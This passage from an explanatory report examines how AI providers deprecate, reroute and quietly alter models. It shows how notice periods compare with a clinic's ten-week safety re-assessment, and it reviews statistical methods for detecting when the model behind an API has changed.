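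The API has its own versions, so the clinic needs to pin the API version as well as the model. For example, Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 removed temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's choice of words varies. Requests to that version that include the setting return an error, whichever model they name, but deployers on earlier API versions can still use it with older models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting. If the clinic had chosen a low temperature to keep replies consistent, it would learn of Anthropic's change from its first failed request, but the replies from Google's models would not show that the setting had been ignored.

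### An error or another model's answer

Deprecation is the announcement that a provider will withdraw a model, and retirement is the withdrawal itself. (Companies use the words loosely. In Microsoft's documentation a "Deprecated" model still works, but in the status field that a customer's software reads, the same word means that the model has gone.)

When OpenAI retires a model, it stops accepting requests. Anthropic's API returns a "not found" error. AWS's *Model lifecycle* says requests also fail on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for hosting other companies' models, and customers are not automatically moved to a newer model. Google used to do this too. In December 2025, its *Gemini deprecations* defined a shutdown as the point at which a model is "completely turned off". During 2026, Google increasingly routed Gemini API requests for retired models to other models automatically, so customers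 got another model's answers instead of an error.

An error is safer for the clinic's argument because a chatbot that has stopped answering can't give unsafe advice, and staff find out at once. Suppose the clinic handles 40 urgent conversations a day and the replacement gives unsafe advice in 1 of every 200. If nobody notices the switch for 90 days, the replacement will give unsafe advice in about 18 of 3,600 urgent conversations, before the filter and the nurse step in. The tested version, at its claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, would do so in three or four.

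The error can also harm patients. If the clinic takes two days to get its chatbot working again, 80 patients with urgent problems will get no answer, and some of them may come to more harm than the 18 would have. The clinic can reduce that harm by preparing a fallback for failed requests, such as a fixed message with the emergency number and the clinic's telephone line. With routing, no request fails, so nothing triggers the fallback. Routing is probably the better choice for a recipe app, because an odd answer does little damage and an outage annoys everyone.

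Routing requests to another model doesn't always keep a product running, either. Some deployers write the opening words of the model's reply themselves and let the model continue from there. Google now routes requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which rejects requests that use this technique, according to Google Cloud. Deployers that rely on it could therefore get errors, even though the routing is meant to prevent them, while other deployers get answers from a model they haven't tested.

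Microsoft lets the customer decide. On its standard types of deployment, a customer can choose one of three settings:

- OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable upgrades the deployment when Microsoft sets a new default version.
- OnceCurrentVersionExpired keeps the current version until it retires and then upgrades.
- NoAutoUpgrade never upgrades, and the deployment stops working when its version retires.

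Only the last of these guarantees that the clinic's patients never reach a version the clinic did not choose. The middle one keeps the version fixed for a year or more and then switches to automatic routing. Microsoft does not upgrade provisioned deployments, for which customers reserve capacity, so those customers have to migrate manually.

On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two GPT-4o snapshots, from May and August 2024, and upgraded Standard deployments, which run in a single region, to GPT-5.1. This moved them to a new generation of models, a larger change than the term "version upgrade" suggests. Microsoft had not offered GPT-5.1 as a Standard deployment anywhere before that day, when the upgrade introduced it in eight regions. A clinic could have tested GPT-5.1 beforehand through Microsoft's global service, but not in the single-region deployment its patients would use.

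### Google's record in 2026

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash in June 2025. That December, it said it would shut them down no earlier than June 2026. Deployers who tried to prepare found only preview models as replacements, as one complained in the forum thread *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*. Testing a preview would have helped them little, since it could change again before its general release. On 2 April, Google moved the retirement date to 16 October, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* (2026).

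In July, requests for Gemini 2.5 models briefly failed, three months before the listed shutdown date. Developers in the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported a message that the model was "no longer available". One described a "massive production outage", and another had built a bachelor's thesis on the model. Service came back while they were still posting, and one of them guessed that somebody at Google had disabled the wrong model. The failure didn't undermine safety arguments, because nobody got an answer from an untested model, but several deployers evidently had no fallback.

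On 18 September Google restricted the 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them. It wrote in its change log that the models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them "until further notice". On 2 November, 45 days later, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash and gave customers 29 days before it would start routing their requests to other models on 1 December, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that reproduces companies' announcements. Requests for 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 2.5 Flash go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and Flash-Lite is cheaper still, so each replacement comes from a lower tier of a newer generation. The replacement may well be better on most tasks, but nobody had tested it on the clinic's tasks.

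Newer models were replaced sooner. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August with an introductory price valid until 31 December. It deprecated the model on 8 October, 56 days after release, and began routing its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The change log contains no earlier warning. Also on 8 October, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. Google had recommended 3.5 Flash as one of two replacements when it shut down the Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June, so a deployer that chose it had its model changed again 129 days after that shutdown.

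Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced on 13 October as its most capable model, lasts a week longer than 3.7 Flash. According to Releasebot's copy of the log for 1 December, Google gives customers 14 days before it routes Argon requests to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google says the two models share an API format, limits and prices, "so existing integrations keep working". That holds for the software, but a safety argument is about what the model writes. On that, Google warns only that Carbon may reason for longer on complex tasks, which can make replies slower and more expensive.

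Google has some reason to route requests for a retired version to another model. Keeping every version in service takes hardware that could run newer models, and deployers usually don't want their products to break overnight. Google also publishes where each request will go. If the clinic knows the date of the change, it can program its software to stop calling the old name that day and show the fallback message instead of sending requests to a different model. It couldn't do this for Gemini 3.7 Flash because it had no date.

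### A ten-week re-assessment

How much notice is enough depends on how long re-assessment takes, meaning the work of checking whether the safety argument still holds and repairing it. In this invented schedule, the clinic has to move its chatbot to a replacement model:

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the provider's migration guide, get access to the replacement and adapt the software |
| 2–3 | Revise the system prompt until the new model follows it |
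| 4 | Run 3,000 new urgent test conversations with the filter off |
| 5–7 | Clinicians read all the replies |
| 8 | Elicit unsafe replies, retune the filter, and count its misses and false alarms |
| 9 | Nurses practise on conversations that the filter flags |
| 10 | Rewrite the safety argument, get it approved and switch over |

Reading the conversations takes the longest. At three minutes each, 3,000 conversations take 150 hours, or three weeks for three clinicians who can each spare about 17 hours a week from their patients. A clinic with more money could shorten the schedule by paying for more reading time, and some of the other work could overlap. But the schedule assumes that the new model passes on the first attempt.

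That is optimistic, even for a good model. The clinic's claim requires 3,000 conversations without a single unsafe reply. Suppose that the replacement's true rate is 1 in 3,000, three times better than the clinic claims. The chance of a clean run is then

(1 − 1/3,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.37

So the test would find at least one unsafe reply almost two times out of three. If the clinic then changes its system prompt to fix the problem, it has a new configuration and must repeat weeks 4 to 7, which brings the total to 14 weeks, or 98 days. The clinic could instead plan from the start to read about 4,750 conversations, which would support the same claim even if one reply were unsafe. The extra reading would add nearly two weeks, whether or not the test found an unsafe reply.

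Gemini 3.7 Flash was available on the Gemini API for 56 days, and Gemini 4 Argon will have been available for 63. A clinic that needs ten weeks (70 days) to test a model would have finished after Google had stopped serving it there, even if testing began on the day of release.

### How much notice do providers give?

The table sets the policies of December 2026 against the ten-week schedule.

| Company | Notice before a generally available model retires | What happens then | Time left after ten weeks |
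|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | Requests fail | About 16 weeks |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail | 10 days short |
| Google (Gemini API) | Varies by model; 0, 14 and 29 days in the cases above | Another model answers | 41 to 70 days short |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before; replacement available about 90 days before | Upgrade or failure, depending on type and setting | About 20 days, counted from the replacement's arrival |
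| Amazon (models launched since 7 September 2026) | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail | About 16 weeks, or 25 days short |

Microsoft's 90 days are also too short if the clinic has to repeat its test. Microsoft says it names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days ahead because an earlier choice might no longer be the best model by the time customers moved. This helps customers who want the best model but makes planning harder for those who need time to test it. Customers with provisioned deployments may get the replacement in their own region only about 30 days before retirement. In Microsoft's government clouds, the old and new versions usually overlap for 30 days.

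Previews get less notice everywhere. OpenAI may retire them with about two weeks' notice, and Microsoft gives 30 days. OpenAI also promises only three months for specialised variants, such as its coding models. Both companies reserve the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, which is reasonable. If a provider discovers that a model is dangerous, the clinic should want it withdrawn before the ten weeks are up, and should prefer that its requests return an error while it looks for a replacement.

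Anthropic used to give more notice before retiring models. In the autumn of 2024, its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for public models, except for the little-used Claude 1 family, which got 60 days. It also guaranteed that new models would be available for at least a year from launch. Opus 3 got 189 days' notice in June 2025, Sonnet 3.5 got 76 days that August and Sonnet 3.7 got 114 days that October. Since then, Anthropic has given 60 to 62 days' notice for every model it has deprecated with a fixed retirement date. The company says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges that this brings safety-related risks.

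Anthropic now offers a weaker form of the one-year guarantee. It gives each active model a "tentative" date, usually a year after release, before which it does not expect to retire the model. Sonnet 4.5 has a snapshot dated 29 September 2025. Anthropic gave notice of its retirement on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, after 14 months. A clinic that began its ten weeks on the day of release could have used the result for almost a year. Haiku 4.5's tentative date passed in October 2026, so Anthropic could now give 60 days' notice at any time.

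OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a general model, but on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. The snapshots on the list, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, are general models, not the chat, coding or research variants for which OpenAI promises only three months. OpenAI does not say that safety or compliance forced a faster timetable, and gives no other reason. It kept to six months for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1, and even for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding variant for which it had promised only three. A deployer that planned around the published minimum lost half of its time. The clinic's schedule fits within the remaining 92 days if the replacement passes the test the first time, but runs six days over if the clinic has to repeat the test.

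The formal notice period is the minimum time a deployer has to re-assess. The clinic could gain time by testing a successor when it comes out, while the provider still fully supports the old version. Sensible deployers do this, but it makes re-assessment almost continuous, and a clinic that has just spent 150 hours reading conversations may not want to start again because a provider has released a new model.

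Testing tools can disappear too. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its evaluation tools (the dashboard, the API and the graders that score a model's answers) on 30 November. It directed customers to Promptfoo, another testing tool. Eight days later it announced that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December. A deployer that had built its GPT-5 tests in OpenAI's dashboard therefore had to move both the tests and the product in the same half-year. OpenAI also closed a feature that stored customers' prompts on its servers, and told customers to move the prompts into their own code. Keeping prompts there is better for a safety argument anyway, because the deployer can then record exactly which wording it tested.

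### The same model on different hosts

A cloud company that hosts other companies' models can set its own retirement dates for them. Microsoft retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o for standard deployments in March 2026, while OpenAI will serve it until January 2027. But Microsoft plans to run versions that customers fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) until October 2027, while OpenAI will shut down such versions together with the original.

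Google's two services do not always list the same retirement date for a model. A deployer asked in the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why the Gemini API listed no shutdown date for that model when the enterprise platform gave 20 October 2026. The versions available on each service can also differ. On 16 November, Google Cloud listed Gemini 3.7 Flash among the models that work with a new discount tier on the enterprise platform, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had begun answering requests for it with 3.8 Flash. The same identifier apparently led to different models, depending on which service received the request.

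These differences can help a deployer that is willing to move between platforms. When Google made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite generally available on 7 May, it gave Gemini API customers 18 days to leave the preview. The enterprise platform did not retire the preview until July. One enterprise customer wrote in *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* that its system used the preview's output as a strict criterion for decisions, and that even minor changes posed "a serious risk to the entire system". Relying on a preview in this way seems unwise, but the extra six weeks were presumably welcome.

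Location can narrow the choice further. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app that had to keep its processing in Canada reported that the app could not move to any of the recommended replacements, because they ran only in the United States, the European Union or a worldwide pool. Google gave two dates for the change, 16 October in its documentation and 20 October in an email, but did not add Gemini 3.8 Flash in Canada until 9 November. The app's old model may have kept running, because it was due to enter an extended-access period in October, but for most of the notice period the developer had no replacement to test.

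The retirement dates on a model maker's website may not apply to customers who use the model through a cloud platform. AWS warns that only the dates on its own model cards apply to Bedrock, except for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's timetable. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells cloud platform customers to check the dates themselves and not wait for an email.

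### Keeping an old version longer

A deployer can sometimes pay to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity, meaning hardware reserved for them, on which the model can keep running. Customers have to ask its sales department for this. AWS lets a customer arrange an extension privately with the model's maker. Microsoft grants no extensions.

Bedrock also has a public version of this for many older models. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, models launched before 7 September 2026 spend at least six months in a "Legacy" state before they retire. Those with retirement dates after 1 February 2026 move into extended access after at least three months in that state, and the model's maker sets the price. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a blog post for people studying for an AWS exam, gives the extended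 rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from December 2025 as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is 50% more than Google charges in December 2026 for Gemini 4 Carbon, a far more capable model. For a small clinic, the bill would still be minor compared with the cost of 150 hours of clinicians' time.

A deployer can easily lose access to an old version through neglect. AWS may cut off a customer's access to a Legacy model after 15 days without use. Microsoft restricts deprecated models to subscriptions that have already deployed them, so a new subscription can't use them even if it belongs to the same company. If the clinic switches to a new model and keeps the old one in reserve, it should send the old one a few requests every week. Otherwise it may be unable to go back when the new model causes problems.

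The most durable form of pinning is to run a model whose developer publishes its weights, because nobody can withdraw a file that the clinic has already downloaded. In July 2026 Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would retire hosted versions of 16 such models, including ones from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. A deployer that used Google's copy had to move, but it could keep the model it had tested by running the same weights on another host or its own machines. It would still need to check the model after the move, because a new host may use different numerical precision or serving software.

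Self-hosting makes the clinic responsible for what the provider used to do. It has to buy or rent the chips, keep the serving software secure, run its own safety classifiers and find its own bugs. Anthropic's engineers took weeks to diagnose three faults in a system they had built, and a clinic has no such engineers. The clinic would also give up the proprietary models, and a weaker model may harm more patients than a stronger one that keeps changing, even if the weaker model never changes.

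An old version also keeps its faults. Anthropic no longer updates the models it classes as "legacy", so if people discover a new way to get past such a model's safeguards, the clinic probably has to defend against it without Anthropic's help. Deployers will also be less able to fix faults in OpenAI's models by fine-tuning, because on 6 January 2027 OpenAI will stop even active customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform.

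Medical guidance also changes. If regulators withdraw a drug after a model's training ends, the model may keep recommending it, and the clinic's claim can become false even though the model has not changed since staff tested it. The clinic can add a warning about the drug to its system prompt, but that changes the instructions it tested.

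## Can a deployer find out that the model changed?

Pinning a model version doesn't stop a provider from changing its filters, routing or serving software, and a deployer that calls an alias can get a new version on any day. To detect such changes, a deployer can read what the provider publishes or question the model repeatedly and compare the replies. Reading takes less work, so the clinic would probably start there.

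### What providers publish

In an August 2026 scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall rated how much companies disclose about changes to models already in use. They scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on 29 questions, and seven hosts on four more. The questions include whether a customer can pin an exact version and whether the change log describes changes in behaviour as well as new releases.

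One rater gave all the scores, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a quotation and a source for each. A co-author then audited the evidence but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. A zero means the rater found no public disclosure, though the company may still do the work internally.

The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. The individual counts are more useful to a deployer than the totals:

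| What a deployer might look for | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in the API's model names | 9 |
| A change log | 8 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Instructions for pinning a snapshot | 5 |
| Log entries on changed behaviour in existing models | 3 or 4 |
| Log entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the snapshot tested | 1, in part |
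| A way to tie an API answer to a safety evaluation | 0 |

(For changed behaviour, the paper gives four in its text and three in its scores.)

Providers record launches and prices carefully, but most say little about changes to a model that customers already use. If a provider doesn't list which version each alias points to, a clinic that calls the model by an alias can't look up which version answered a patient on a given day. Only two providers publish a change log that software can read, so a clinic using any of the other seven needs someone to remember to check for changes.

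The hosts did somewhat better on their own four questions, and six of the seven scored three points out of four. They mostly lost the fourth point because they didn't disclose how they had altered a model to run it. Only Together AI stated the numerical precision of each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses to serve the same weights.

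### The broken chain of custody

A chain of custody is a checkable link from a published safety evaluation to the model being served. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the evaluation must name one fixed version that customers can still call, and describe its methods well enough for an outsider to repeat them. The outsider also needs a way to confirm that an answer from the API came from that version, and none of the nine providers offers one.

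GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in their sample. OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores for several categories of harmful content, but the card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced them. It lists the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the clinic's software calls gpt-5-2025-08-07. The clinic therefore can't tell from the card whether the scores it wants to cite apply to the model it uses.

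Even if the clinic had named the snapshot, nothing public would have let it check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name were the ones OpenAI evaluated. The clinic should record the model name that the API returns with each answer, because it would reveal an openly labelled switch. But OpenAI fills in that field, so a matching name doesn't prove that the system is unchanged. The clinic also can't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policy applied to the evaluated system, because the policy covers OpenAI's whole service.

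Anthropic comes closest to completing the chain. Since Claude 4.6, it has documented its undated model names as fixed versions, and according to its system card for Opus 4.7, it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. For some dangerous capabilities, though, the card reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the reported score may come from a model that customers can't call.

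Six of the nine providers document substantial new evaluations for major releases, so these gaps don't show that providers neglect safety testing. But customers can't match the results to the product they buy.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reached the same conclusion about 13 providers, seven of them developers and six of them hosts. None met its standard for a full chain of custody. The audit also included four small experiments on live systems:

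- One examined replies that steer a user away from a risky request without refusing it.
- One compared different endpoints for DeepSeek V3. (An endpoint is a particular model as served by a particular company.)
- One compared languages within a single deployment.
- One sent repeatable requests over 30 days.

Behaviour could vary in each of these respects. The paper cautions that nobody can cleanly attribute the variation to one cause, because the public can't match the deployed system to one evaluated version. A clinic can still act on such findings. For instance, if it tested its chatbot only in English, it has little basis for a claim about patients who write in Spanish.

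Replicate, one of the hosts in the scorecard, already offers a stronger link. It identifies each version by a content hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who recorded the hash during a test can request exactly the same files months later.

The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies, and the same files can give slightly different results on different chips. But the method works in a commercial service, which supports Abraham and Bucknall's view that the missing links are a choice rather than a technical necessity. The method would be harder to apply to a large provider's whole system. If the hash covered every filter and routing rule, it might change daily, and the clinic would have to work out which changes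 mattered.

### What a change log entry leaves out

Some announcements tell deployers what changed and what to do next. In its *Changelog* (2026) entry for 25 September, OpenAI reported fixing a bug that had "degraded image understanding" in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and recommended "rerunning your evaluations" to customers whose products use images.

Suppose the clinic lets patients send photographs of rashes. Its staff would still need to know:

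- whether the bug had been present since OpenAI released both models on 22 September, or began later
- when the fix reached all the servers, so that staff could identify the patients who got the worse version
- which kinds of image it affected, and how badly
- whether other companies that host the models had installed the fix.

Both models kept their names, so staff had no separate name they could use to call the faulty version and measure the difference. Unless they had saved some of its replies, they would have nothing to compare with the new ones.

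When OpenAI fixed a similar fault in GPT-5.4 on 13 March, it wrote that some image tasks might improve and that "No action is required". But a deployer that had written its instructions to work around the fault might need to revise them. On 3 February OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster for API customers and that "Model and model weights are unchanged". This rules out retraining, but the faster software might still give different replies. One of Anthropic's faults in 2025 involved a conversion meant to save time.

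Notices about aliases vary just as much. When OpenAI moved gpt-realtime-mini to a new snapshot in January 2026, it named both the new and old snapshots, so customers could go back. When it updated chat-latest on 7 October, it recommended other models for live products but didn't describe any change in behaviour. Google's entry for its 21 January alias switch lists the new targets but doesn't describe how their replies differ.

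### Comparing two batches of replies

The clinic can also look for changes by testing. A single new reply proves little, because a model chooses its words partly at random and rarely phrases an answer the same way twice. The clinic has to find out whether two batches of replies differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for language-model APIs:

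1. Choose the prompts. The researchers used 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one, by at most 50 tokens.
2. Collect ten replies to each prompt, 250 in total, and store them as a reference.
3. Later, collect another 250 replies in the same way.
4. Take every pair of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. This is the pair's similarity.
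5. Calculate the distance between the batches:

distance = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

6. Mix the replies together, split them at random into two new batches and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the model has changed.

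Suppose two old replies to the same prompt match at 12 positions on average, as do two new replies, but an old and a new reply match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, an old and a new reply would also match at about 12 positions, and the distance would be close to zero.

The test doesn't require known correct answers, so the clinic could use real patients' questions as prompts without asking a clinician to read the replies.

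With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or watermarked (adjusted to leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning more than half of the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the new training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Retraining a model for one purpose evidently changes its replies on unrelated subjects, so a deployer can notice the retraining without guessing what the provider was trying to improve.

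In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints differed, whereas testing at the 5% level would be expected to flag only one or two by chance. Some differed more from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have.

The researchers could use Llama's published weights as an independent reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also relies on published weights, but needs only one API reply per prompt. The tester generates many replies from the reference model and checks where the API's reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. If the ranks cluster, the API is probably serving a different model.

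The clinic can't do this with a proprietary model because it has no copy of the weights. It has to use earlier replies from the provider as the reference, preferably ones collected at the same time as its safety test. *You've Changed* (2025), which compares measurable features of two collections of text, warns that the model can change while the tester is still collecting replies. The reference would then mix replies from two versions, and so would the results of a safety test that was running when the model was updated.

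### Cheaper tests

A deployer that wants to check every hour needs a cheaper test than one that takes 250 replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply. Even one token of output can yield several precise numbers, because some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them. A log probability is the logarithm of the chance that the model gives to a token.

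These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, partly because each request shares a chip with other customers' requests. The researchers therefore compared averages, measuring the gap between each candidate token's average log probability in the old batch and in the new one. Their test statistic is the mean of these gaps over all the tokens, and random reshuffling shows how large it would get by chance.

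At the GPT-4.1 prices the researchers used, one such request an hour costs $0.14 a year, while sending Gao and colleagues' 25 prompts every hour would cost $146. The researchers compared the methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. They scored how well each method separated changed from unchanged models, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Their own method scored 0.915 and Gao and colleagues' scored 0.670. Many of the alterations were tiny, sometimes a single step of further training, so the lower score doesn't mean that Gao and colleagues' test would miss a new model generation.

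All the methods had trouble detecting light fine-tuning, which changes the model far less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Anthropic listed it among its covert limits on Claude Fable 5.

From June to December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers, most of them for only part of that time. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the weights to stay the same. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

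The researchers detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate, they would have detected about six in the 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, so OpenAI's models seem to have been more stable than average. The clinic's formula for a clean test gives a 95% upper bound of 3/6.9 changes per endpoint-year, or roughly one change per endpoint every 2.3 years. The researchers counted only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones.

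This method works only where the API returns log probabilities. The researchers could reach many companies' models through a gateway called OpenRouter, but only 23% of those endpoints returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text a model returns. It looks for prompts, called border inputs, on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. With randomness set to its minimum, a model gives the same first token to most prompts every time, but on a border input it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model then gives only one of the two.

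To find border inputs, the tester sends the model many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per input, or 15 tokens in all.

Fifteen tokens can be enough because agreement across all five prompts is unlikely by chance. If the model is split evenly between two answers, it gives the same answer three times in a row with probability

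2 × (1/2)^3 = 1/4

The chance that this happens on all five prompts is (1/4)^5, or about 1 in 1,000. If an update has broken all five ties, it happens every time.

Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices and scored 0.90 on a similar benchmark, against 0.61 for the best rival method that also used only the output text. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. Together AI's change log confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, the company had begun redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a larger one, a kind of automatic routing the clinic would want to catch.

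Eight changes in 23 days is a high rate, but the endpoints in that trial were cheap, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens. The benchmark models had at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. The method is still largely untested on the models that a clinic would choose.

### False alarms and blind spots

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If the clinic ran it every day, it could expect

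365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms a year

If clinicians had to read 3,000 conversations after each false alarm, they would spend 2,700 hours a year checking a model that had not changed, which is more than a full-time job.

The clinic could wait for two alarms in a row. That would cut false alarms to about one a year (365 × 0.05²) if the daily results were independent. They aren't, because the clinic compares each day's batch with the same stored reference. If the reference happens to be unusual, false alarms will come in clusters. A larger reference batch reduces this problem.

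Waiting for two alarms in a row also delays detection. If the test catches a real change on 77% of days, the clinic needs about three days on average to get both alarms. That is acceptable for a permanent switch to a new model, but too slow for a change like Grok's bad instructions of July 2025, which were live for only 16 hours.

Changes that affect few prompts are harder to catch. Anthropic expected its covert limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If a tester had picked 25 prompts at random from that traffic, the chance of including an affected prompt would have been under 1%, and sending the same 25 prompts every day for a year would not have raised it.

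The same is true of a safety filter that reacts only to messages about overdoses. The letter "x" will never trigger it, however precisely the test measures the reply. The clinic should therefore include its own dangerous cases among the prompts, which Gao and colleagues' method allows, even though they cost more to run. Between those runs, the clinic can still use the one-letter test to check for retrained weights.

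A test can also miss faults that affect only some requests. In August 2025, Anthropic at first misrouted 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. A test of 250 replies would have included about two from the wrong servers, too few to stand out. A customer whose requests kept reaching the right servers might have seen none.

Tests of the first token can also miss changes in the length of replies. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten replies at busy times by adjusting when the model stops, which would leave the first token unchanged. They consider such changes rare, but the clinic would still care about them, because a shorter reply could omit the sentence about when to call an ambulance, which often comes last.

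A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them from a stored copy. The researchers think that being caught doing this would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Deployers have more reason to worry about ordinary restrictions. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there. It did not impose this minimum on its own API. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard also have terms that could restrict benchmarking.

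### Losing the temperature setting

Border inputs work best at a very low temperature, where the model's choice of words varies least. A model gives each possible token a score z, and its probability is proportional to

e^(z/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied, and an update raises the score of one by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 52.5%. A tester would need roughly 3,100 replies for an 80% chance of detecting so small a shift at the 5% level. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 1/(1 + e^(−10)), which is over 99.99%. Six replies are then enough, because an evenly split model gives six identical answers only about 3% of the time.

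Deployers are losing this control. Anthropic's latest API version rejects temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, which limit the tokens the model may choose from. On earlier versions, Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if a customer changes any of the three from its default. The company says such settings no longer apply to current models and recommends guiding behaviour through the prompt.

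Google deprecated the same three settings on 21 July 2026 and now tells customers, in its developer guide, to remove them when they move to its newer Flash models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither custom temperatures nor log probabilities, so deployers can't run either of the cheap tests on it. Providers have a reason to withhold log probabilities, since researchers have used them to extract hidden details of proprietary models.

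Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom temperature without warning, although Google's documentation page *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists an error for settings that penalise repeated words. OpenRouter ignores the settings withdrawn for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own API would reject them. A tester who set the temperature to its minimum to search for border inputs would wrongly believe that the setting had taken effect. Many ordinary prompts would then produce more than one answer and look like border inputs.

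Losing the temperature setting also makes simpler checks less repeatable. With temperature at zero, a clinic could save 200 questions and look closely at any answer that changed. This method was imperfect because replies still varied a little, and a fixed temperature didn't stop the provider from replacing the snapshot. Without the setting, answers routinely change from run to run, so staff have to collect several replies to each question and compare how often each answer appears.

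Gao and colleagues' test still works because they designed it for a temperature of 1. A batch is ten rounds of their 25 prompts, and running one every day would cost about $61 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices above, which even a small clinic can afford. The bigger problem is that the clinic can now miss small changes to the weights that would have broken a tie.

### What a detected change means

None of these tests measures safety. An alarm may mean that the provider has retrained the model or only moved it to newer chips. Chauvin and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish the two, and recommend it as a cheap trigger for a fuller investigation. A real change can also be an improvement. Testing whether the clinic's safety claim still holds is a separate and much larger job.

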